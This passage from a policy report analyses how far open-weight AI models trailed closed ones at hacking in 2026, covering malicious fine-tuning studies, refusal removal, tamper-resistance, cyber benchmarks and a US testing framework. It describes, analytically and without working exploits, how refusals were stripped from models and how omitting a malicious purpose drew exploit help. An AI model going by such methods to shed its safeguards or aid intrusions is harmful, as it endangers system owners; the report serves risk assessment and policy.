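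Nobody trained these models to break into systems, but attackers also need to understand software flaws. *Minerva* (2026), which describes similar training of four open-weight models to analyse cyber threats for defence, acknowledges that scores on exploit-related tests may rise as a side effect. The side effect comes from a better understanding of how flaws work and how attackers use them. Fine-tuning a model for defence may therefore make it somewhat better at offence too, though exploiting a flaw takes more than knowing about it.

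### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI tried both kinds of fine-tuning on the private copies of gpt-oss it made before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing. They assumed the attacker could train an existing model at length but not build a comparable one from scratch. They trained the copies with the system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

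The researchers first removed the model's refusals. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on a difficult science test. They used this version as the basis for the experiments in biology and hacking.

For biology, they gathered specialist questions and trained the model to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

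Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on their other biology tests. The 1.2-point deficit that Zhang reports may refer to a different version or combination of tests. The fine-tuned model generally matched or somewhat outperformed the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped with further tests, in which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

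However, the researchers had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with them and overstates what gpt-oss added.

In the hacking experiment, removing refusals made no difference, because gpt-oss had never refused on the hacking tests. Wallace and colleagues then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional-level ones that they had kept out of the training set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The browser was little help, since the model left it unused in 74 per cent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 per cent. The researchers also set up five simulated networks, in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete operation. Every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

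Other attempts to raise the score, such as having gpt-oss imitate solutions by an early version of o3, each added at most four percentage points and left the model below o3.

Amazon's training raised the largest Qwen3 model's score by about half, while OpenAI, with far better resources, barely raised gpt-oss's score. Wallace and colleagues suggest this was because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks with tools, and most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Qwen3 probably had more room to improve, since Zhuo and colleagues found that most open models lacked the planning and tool use that hacking requires.

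If this explanation is right, outsiders can improve a model most when its developer has left easy gains behind. They can add less to a thoroughly trained model, but only because its developer has already trained more skill into it, which can include hacking skill. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two open-weight models trained before release on cybersecurity tasks, along with coding, visual and general office work. Their scores on Xiaomi's own hacking test rose steadily during the training. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had already raised the question of hacking skill added after training.

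### Why a later attacker could do better

OpenAI was trying to estimate how good at hacking a model could become through fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why the estimate may be too low. Their training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several AI agents. They also left out a further round of training on large amounts of text, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. These limitations matter more now that some people want such tests to be a condition of release.

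Repeated attempts could also make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated from repeated trials that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Somebody is likely to notice hundreds of failed attempts to break into a live system, but an attacker who searches a private copy of open-source software for flaws can let the model keep trying.

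Zhuo and colleagues found that scores rose roughly in proportion to the number of training records, up to all 486 they had, so a larger collection would probably have helped. Better training material has appeared since. In 2026 Xiaomi published a training system and automatically checked tasks in several fields, which saves others some of the engineering. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, across every field it trained them in. These are the company's own figures and cover only that stage, but the larger sum is within the budget OpenAI gave its imaginary attacker.

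Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker they are testing against, including their skills, money, organisation and time horizon. OpenAI was fairly explicit about skills and money, but it could not test with methods that did not exist yet. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

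A well-equipped team tried hard to make gpt-oss better at hacking and failed, so it is unlikely that an amateur could have done much better at the time. But the result is weak evidence about other models, especially later ones that are better at long tasks. An attacker in 2026 would have little reason to start from gpt-oss if a stronger model was available for download.

### Training a model to resist tampering

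Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would ease these concerns. One approach is to train the model so that later attempts to restore harmful behaviour fail or take much longer. Casper and colleagues find that such methods perform much worse when other teams test them than their inventors report. The inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In other teams' tests, ordinary safeguards fail within dozens of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and the best methods last for several hundred.

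Methods that withstand more fine-tuning tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent, which few developers would accept. Requiring more steps would not necessarily be much of an obstacle either. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker might have more trouble finding suitable training data, but they think it is unclear how much of a barrier that is. They also point out that these methods usually prepare a model for a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker can choose from many, such as merging the model with another or deleting parts of it.

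Hacking poses an additional problem because, to prevent people from adding hacking skill, a developer would have to make the model resist learning about security at all. If Llama had been made this way, Cisco could not have built Foundation-Sec on it. A model that Cisco could train but a criminal could not would have to distinguish the two by their data, which may look much the same.

### Why filtering suits hacking less well

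Filtering the data a model first learns from has held up better in some fields, according to Casper and colleagues. In experiments that Kyle O'Brien and others published in 2025, models trained on data filtered to remove material on biological threats withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The models could still answer dangerous questions when someone gave them a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

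OpenAI's own data filtering achieved little. The company had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the size of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the datasets, and then compared the two. They found no sign that the reduction had made gpt-oss worse at biology. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that success may depend on how a developer filters the data.

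Deciding what to filter from training data is much harder for hacking than for biology. Most people who use a coding model don't need it to know the details of dangerous pathogens, but they do want it to know how programs handle memory, check passwords and process input from strangers. Somebody looking for flaws needs the same knowledge. Gpt-oss was held back mainly by poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which removing security texts from its training data would not have changed. Developers are working to fix those weaknesses anyway, because they also make a model worse at ordinary programming.

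Missing security knowledge is also fairly easy to add back to a model. Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco gathered billions of tokens of it from the web, including descriptions of known software flaws. They found that the English-language filter behind FineWeb, a large public dataset, would discard these descriptions because their mixture of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments doesn't look like English. The descriptions are public so that defenders can repair their systems, but an attacker can collect them as easily as Cisco did.

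A model can learn some hacking skills by practice. Normann and colleagues automatically generated practice machines, each with a planted weakness, and a program could immediately check whether the model had gained full control. Biology has no equally easy check, because someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a procedure works.

Filtering may still be worthwhile for narrower material that most programmers never need, such as finished malware and working exploits. Nobody knows yet how much time and money this would add for an attacker. Researchers could test it directly by training two models that differ only in whether they saw that material, having the same team fine-tune both for hacking, and comparing the time and money needed to bring each to the same score.

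## April to August 2026: how far open models trailed closed ones in hacking tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the company used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also wrote many exploits with almost no human help. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start repairs before attackers had anything similar.

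That head start would end once somebody published an equally skilled open-weight model, which people could use without applying to Anthropic. How long the head start lasted depended on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), predicted in late May that models as good as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months. This was not strictly a forecast of the lag, because closed models on general sale would also count as widely available.

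### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence on the lag comes from four kinds of test. Capture-the-flag tasks each test a narrow skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them in 73 per cent of its attempts.

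Other tests use flaws in real software. *CyberGym* (2025) gives a model a program's code and a written description of a known flaw, and the model has to produce an input that triggers it. The test covers 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, and in 2025 the best combinations of model and software succeeded on about 20 per cent of the flaws. By June 2026 the top scores were so high that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the test as essentially saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Because the model is given a description of the flaw, a high score is little evidence that it would have found the flaw unaided.

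Triggering a flaw often just crashes the program, but an attacker usually wants to control it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far models get beyond the crash. It uses 41 flaws that Google had already repaired in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives both the vulnerable version and the repair, and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use, to build the most powerful exploit it can. A program checks for 16 achievements, grouped into five stages. One of the later stages is escaping the sandbox, a walled-off area of memory where V8 keeps a page's data.

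The table counts the flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a stage in the best of three attempts.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

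GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, the open-weight models in the table, mostly got little further than triggering a flaw. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use by then, got further but rarely past the sandbox. It did exploit one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's command-line tool instead of their own software. In May 2026, the widest gap on this test was between Mythos Preview and all the other models, open or closed.

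Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's main one, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

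A month later, Mythos Preview's figure had risen to six in ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The figure probably rose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says some testers had first used an early internal version, close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Comparisons with Mythos Preview can therefore differ depending on which version was tested.

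### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, DeepSeek V4-Pro (released in April) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released on 16 June). For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

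The first comparison used 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty: 18 suited to a technical person with little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

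On The Last Ones, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months on the simulated network.

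AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk on the narrow tasks, where the matches between open and closed models stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. AISI has only a few simulated networks, so the evidence from them is weaker, as it acknowledges. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

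The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In February AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above this trend, so the same lag meant a larger difference in ability. Closed models had also improved by the time the analysis appeared. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports, based on AISI's charts, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulated attack.

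AISI warned that matching the closed models of February did not mean that open-weight models would soon repeat the jump made in April. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. If open-weight models kept following the old trend four to seven months behind, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview's lead ran from three to 13 months and a single open-weight release could also beat its trend, as Mythos Preview had.

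### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar estimate by another method. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. It solved 39.3 per cent of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 65.6 for Mythos Preview, 70.5 for GPT-5.5 and 48.4 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was fairly close to Opus 4.8 at solving self-contained problems but much further behind at building exploits.

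To turn such scores into a single measure of hacking ability, CAISI used item response theory, a technique from exam marking. The technique assigns an ability, θ, to each model and a difficulty, δ, to each task, and assumes that the model's probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its charts, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would, with 400 more points, solve it ten times out of 11.

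On this measure, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Its general ability, which also covered mathematics, science and programming, was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. It was therefore somewhat closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall. However, the method assumes that every task lies on one scale of difficulty, so a model that is good at puzzles and poor at exploits receives a middling score that describes neither ability well.

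CAISI also wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose to test whether GLM-5.2 would refuse them. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore get help without fine-tuning the model by leaving out the purpose. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because its testers used only prompts and did not alter the weights.

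For the hacking tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers encounter those filters, and most could not use Mythos Preview at all, so the scores overstate how much more help an attacker would get from closed models than from open ones.

### Kimi K3 finishes the simulated attack

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published their first results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Earlier in the month, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on the same test, with a standard error of 0.9 points, so a difference of two or three points between separate reports means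 little. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, but it did not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to the assessment updated on 12 August. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had drawn almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

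One success in ten attempts is too few to show reliably how often Kimi K3 would succeed: the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But another test also suggests that the model had crossed a threshold. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it ran its own copy of the model and confirmed a solution to a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. No other open-weight model that Irregular had evaluated had solved any of the benchmark's challenges. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026, so Kimi K3 was only some months behind them.

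Kimi K3 still failed every task in Irregular's harder set, which requires a model to research flaws in real targets and prove that they matter. Irregular thought the model lacked reliability over long operations more than security knowledge. It would make progress on a hard target but not reach a confirmed result.

### How the choice of dates and tests changes the lag

Comparing Mythos Preview with Kimi K3 can give several different lags, even though the main dates are clear. The table uses 27 July, Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights, unless it gives another date.

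| What counts as catching up | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once | Restricted preview of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Weights of Kimi K3 due, 27 July | 111 days |
| Finishing it at least once | Restricted preview, 7 April | Kimi K3 first released, 16 July | 100 days |
| Finishing it at least once | GPT-5.5, April | Weights due, 27 July | About three months |
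| Averaging 22 steps on it | Restricted preview, 7 April | Not reached by Kimi K3 | More than 111 days |
| Running its own code in V8 | Restricted preview, 7 April | Not reached in tests published up to 12 August | More than 127 days |

The lag would be several weeks longer if it were measured from when Anthropic and its partners began using Mythos Preview privately. This is the fairest starting date for comparing technical progress, since the model already existed. The date of general release makes more sense for companies outside Project Glasswing, which could not use the model to check their own software in April. That date also matters to a developer that relies on distillation, because it can't train on a closed model's answers until it can obtain them.

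For exploit building, the choice of which release to measure from makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 was generally available in the spring but fell well short of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then surpassed Mythos Preview on that benchmark, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, although OpenAI limited access to its strongest capabilities for defenders. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 soon after GPT-5.6 was released, so by that measure open models had had little time to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

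Open models may have barely trailed closed ones at finding flaws. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common mistake in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and did worse with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. That pattern makes the test a poor guide to general hacking skill, but a company that has made this mistake would still have reason to worry. Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

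Epoch AI reports similar evidence from the start-up AISLE, which claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Defenders can benefit from this skill immediately because they can repair a flaw without an exploit. Open models' lag in building exploits matters more to attackers, at least when no one has published an exploit they can copy.

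### What a larger budget buys

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens in its tests, but attackers are limited by how much they can spend. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

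Repeated attempts could greatly raise Kimi K3's chance of success. If each run had an independent one-in-ten chance, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of finishing the attack at least once. Mythos Preview, at six in ten, would pass 90 per cent with three runs. The models would then differ mostly in cost and time, provided that nobody noticed the failed attempts.

A practitioner's experiment suggests how much the budget can change the ranking. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) gave models ten scenarios in which they had to find and exploit a weakness without help, with limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens. V4-Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, but the two succeeded on different scenarios. When Lebovic took the better result for each scenario, the pair matched Opus 4.7, then one of the leading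 closed models. A complete set of scenarios cost $3.57 with V4-Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7.

Taking the best of two models gives the open-weight side twice as many tokens and a second chance at every scenario. Lebovic considers this fair because most people run out of money before they reach a token limit. A stricter comparison would also have given Opus 4.7 a second try. Ten scenarios are also too few to establish a general lag. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker who can download several models need not rely on the best one alone. AISI and CAISI measured the gap using only the best open model.

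Researchers at the security company XBOW found something similar on a larger scale. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, told Johnson (*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026) that cheaper models can overtake leading ones when given more time. Six months earlier, extra time did not help, because open models would lose track of a long task no matter how long they ran. Expensive models also improve with more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so giving every model more tokens could just as easily have widened the gap.

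### Defended networks and altered models

The Last Ones was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Its designers had built in a route for attackers to follow, nobody was watching for intruders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Later in the year AISI tested closed models on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no planted attack route and with automatic protection running on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had produced the best result in July on the easier network, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones, so they would very probably have failed on Zero Energy too.

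Even Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Some of Windows' built-in protections were also off, because they did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It is even weaker evidence of what the summer's open-weight models could do.

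The software around a model can change its results considerably. When Lee and Brumley sent GPT-5.5 reminders to keep trying and to submit partial work, the number of flaws on which it gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. The same reminders reduced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs stopped early. A skilled attacker would adjust this software to suit the model, which a fair test can't do because it has to treat every model alike.

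Someone with the weights could also alter the model. CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model refused none of the exploit tasks that CAISI checked. Further training in hacking could matter more. It helped Qwen3 far more than gpt-oss, and the published results do not show which of those two GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 resemble. AISI measured the lag of four to seven months from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight one. Outsiders who later improve the open-weight model can shorten the lag for a given level of skill only if they reach that level before the developer releases a better version, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August.

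## June to December 2026: the US testing framework and its exclusion of open models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and two weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The order provided for voluntary government testing of models with advanced hacking skill and did not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials introduced that distinction two months later, in a framework that they showed to some companies but did not publish.

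### The order of 2 June

Trump had come close to signing a stronger order in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, persuaded him to drop it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about AI-led attacks on banks, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then got him to sign a slimmer version. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists two notable differences between the texts. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the responsible agencies must consult.

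*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

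Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, so general release may be later still, although news reports often describe them as the last 30 days before release. An open-weight developer could follow the same sequence, because until it publishes the weights, it holds them as privately as Anthropic holds Claude's. It could let the government and then a few power companies try the model before anyone else.

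The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the order, unlike the White House's 2023 commitments, could have covered a model fine-tuned for hacking that was mediocre at everything else. Because the benchmarks are classified, the model's maker would have had trouble knowing whether the order covered it, and would have had little reason to ask.

The order gives CAISI, which had done most of the US government's public testing of open-weight models, a smaller role than the NSA. The agencies designing the benchmarks and the framework consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent. The order does not name NIST among the bodies the NSA director is to consult about which models to designate.

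The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had the same limit, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The clause stops agencies from citing the order as authority for a licence, but Congress could still create one.

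Other parts of the order could help against attackers who use open-weight models, because they don't depend on a developer's cooperation. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they use. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

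### What officials showed the companies

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, so almost everything known about the text comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

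Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account. Several people briefed on the meetings told its reporters that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

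The definition keeps open-weight models out of government testing before publication, when a bad result could still change the developer's decision to publish, while the statement protects models that people can already download. Officials could therefore drop the exclusion later without removing that protection.

Axios' sources also said that during the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, fewer employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a near-final version gives more representative results but leaves less time to fix problems before release. The shorter time would matter more for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot fix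 copies that people have already downloaded.

Other news organisations also reported that open models were exempt, but they emphasised different aspects. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times led with the Chinese developers whose models would escape testing. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, focused on American models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), in Politico, stressed the lower price of open models.

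| Account | Models the framework covers | Open models it exempts |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Open models in general |
| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | Cutting-edge models that companies submit | Open-weight models, with those of Chinese rivals in the foreground |
| Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar | Closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking skill on benchmarks | Open models made by US companies |
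| Politico, Dahlkamp and colleagues | Top-tier products of US developers | Open-source and open-weight models, described as cheaper |

The four accounts can all be true, because if a covered model has to be closed, every open model is exempt, wherever its developer is. It is unclear whether closed Chinese models are exempt too. They would be under the Journal's version, which requires a covered model to be American, but the definition Axios reported does not mention nationality.

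The exclusion probably changed little for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer for testing. American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia and OpenAI, could have taken part, but the government chose not to ask them. The framework may also cover only some developers of closed models. Ramkumar's sources expected it to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit anything.

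### Foreign developers would not volunteer

Most explanations for the exclusion come from people outside the government. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was never going to suit Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, because it is a way for developers and the government to cooperate before a release. Another source told Axios that companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, and that Chinese developers do not care about this.

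This argument is persuasive about China, but a government can test published weights without the developer's consent, and CAISI has done so. Such tests can come too late to affect a release, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did. CAISI and AISI published their first results for Kimi K3 four days before the weights were due, but the American government had no agreed way to ask Moonshot AI for a delay. A developer can also prevent such early tests by publishing the weights on the day it launches the model.

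Testing models after release also requires a capable testing body. In November, the Associated Press reported on CAISI, which had by then been renamed to include the word "superintelligence" (published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports. Two former officials said staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some thought this might bring CAISI more prominence and money, while others feared the White House would alter or suppress its findings.

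None of this explains why American open-weight models are exempt, since their developers could volunteer.

### Supporting American open models

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models after the excitement over Chinese ones. This fits the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which backed open-weight models and treated foreign models separately. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the plan directed NIST to check leading Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives.

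Industry was also arguing for open models. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that a strong open ecosystem is a better measure of American leadership in AI than any single frontier model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the framework meeting, as Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The timing suggests a possible link, but nobody has shown that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings led to it.

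Although the testing is voluntary, industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later. If the framework covered open models, an American developer might therefore feel obliged to wait 30 days while a Chinese rival such as Moonshot AI, which Washington cannot make wait, published at once. Exempting open models at least avoids that disadvantage.

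The exemption also helps Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Axios that many of the best open models are Chinese. He thought the administration seemed to fear a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a boost the administration probably did not want. Any boost is likely to be small if the framework delays only three American companies by a month at a time.

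Testing could also have helped some American open models find buyers. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, reports that the gap in testing had begun to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing AI suppliers. A bank that wants to run a model on its own machines may prefer an open model but be unable to tell its board that the government has reviewed it, as it could with a closed one. Most start-ups would not have faced a review anyway, because their models would be below the threshold.

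### Whether a month's delay is worth it

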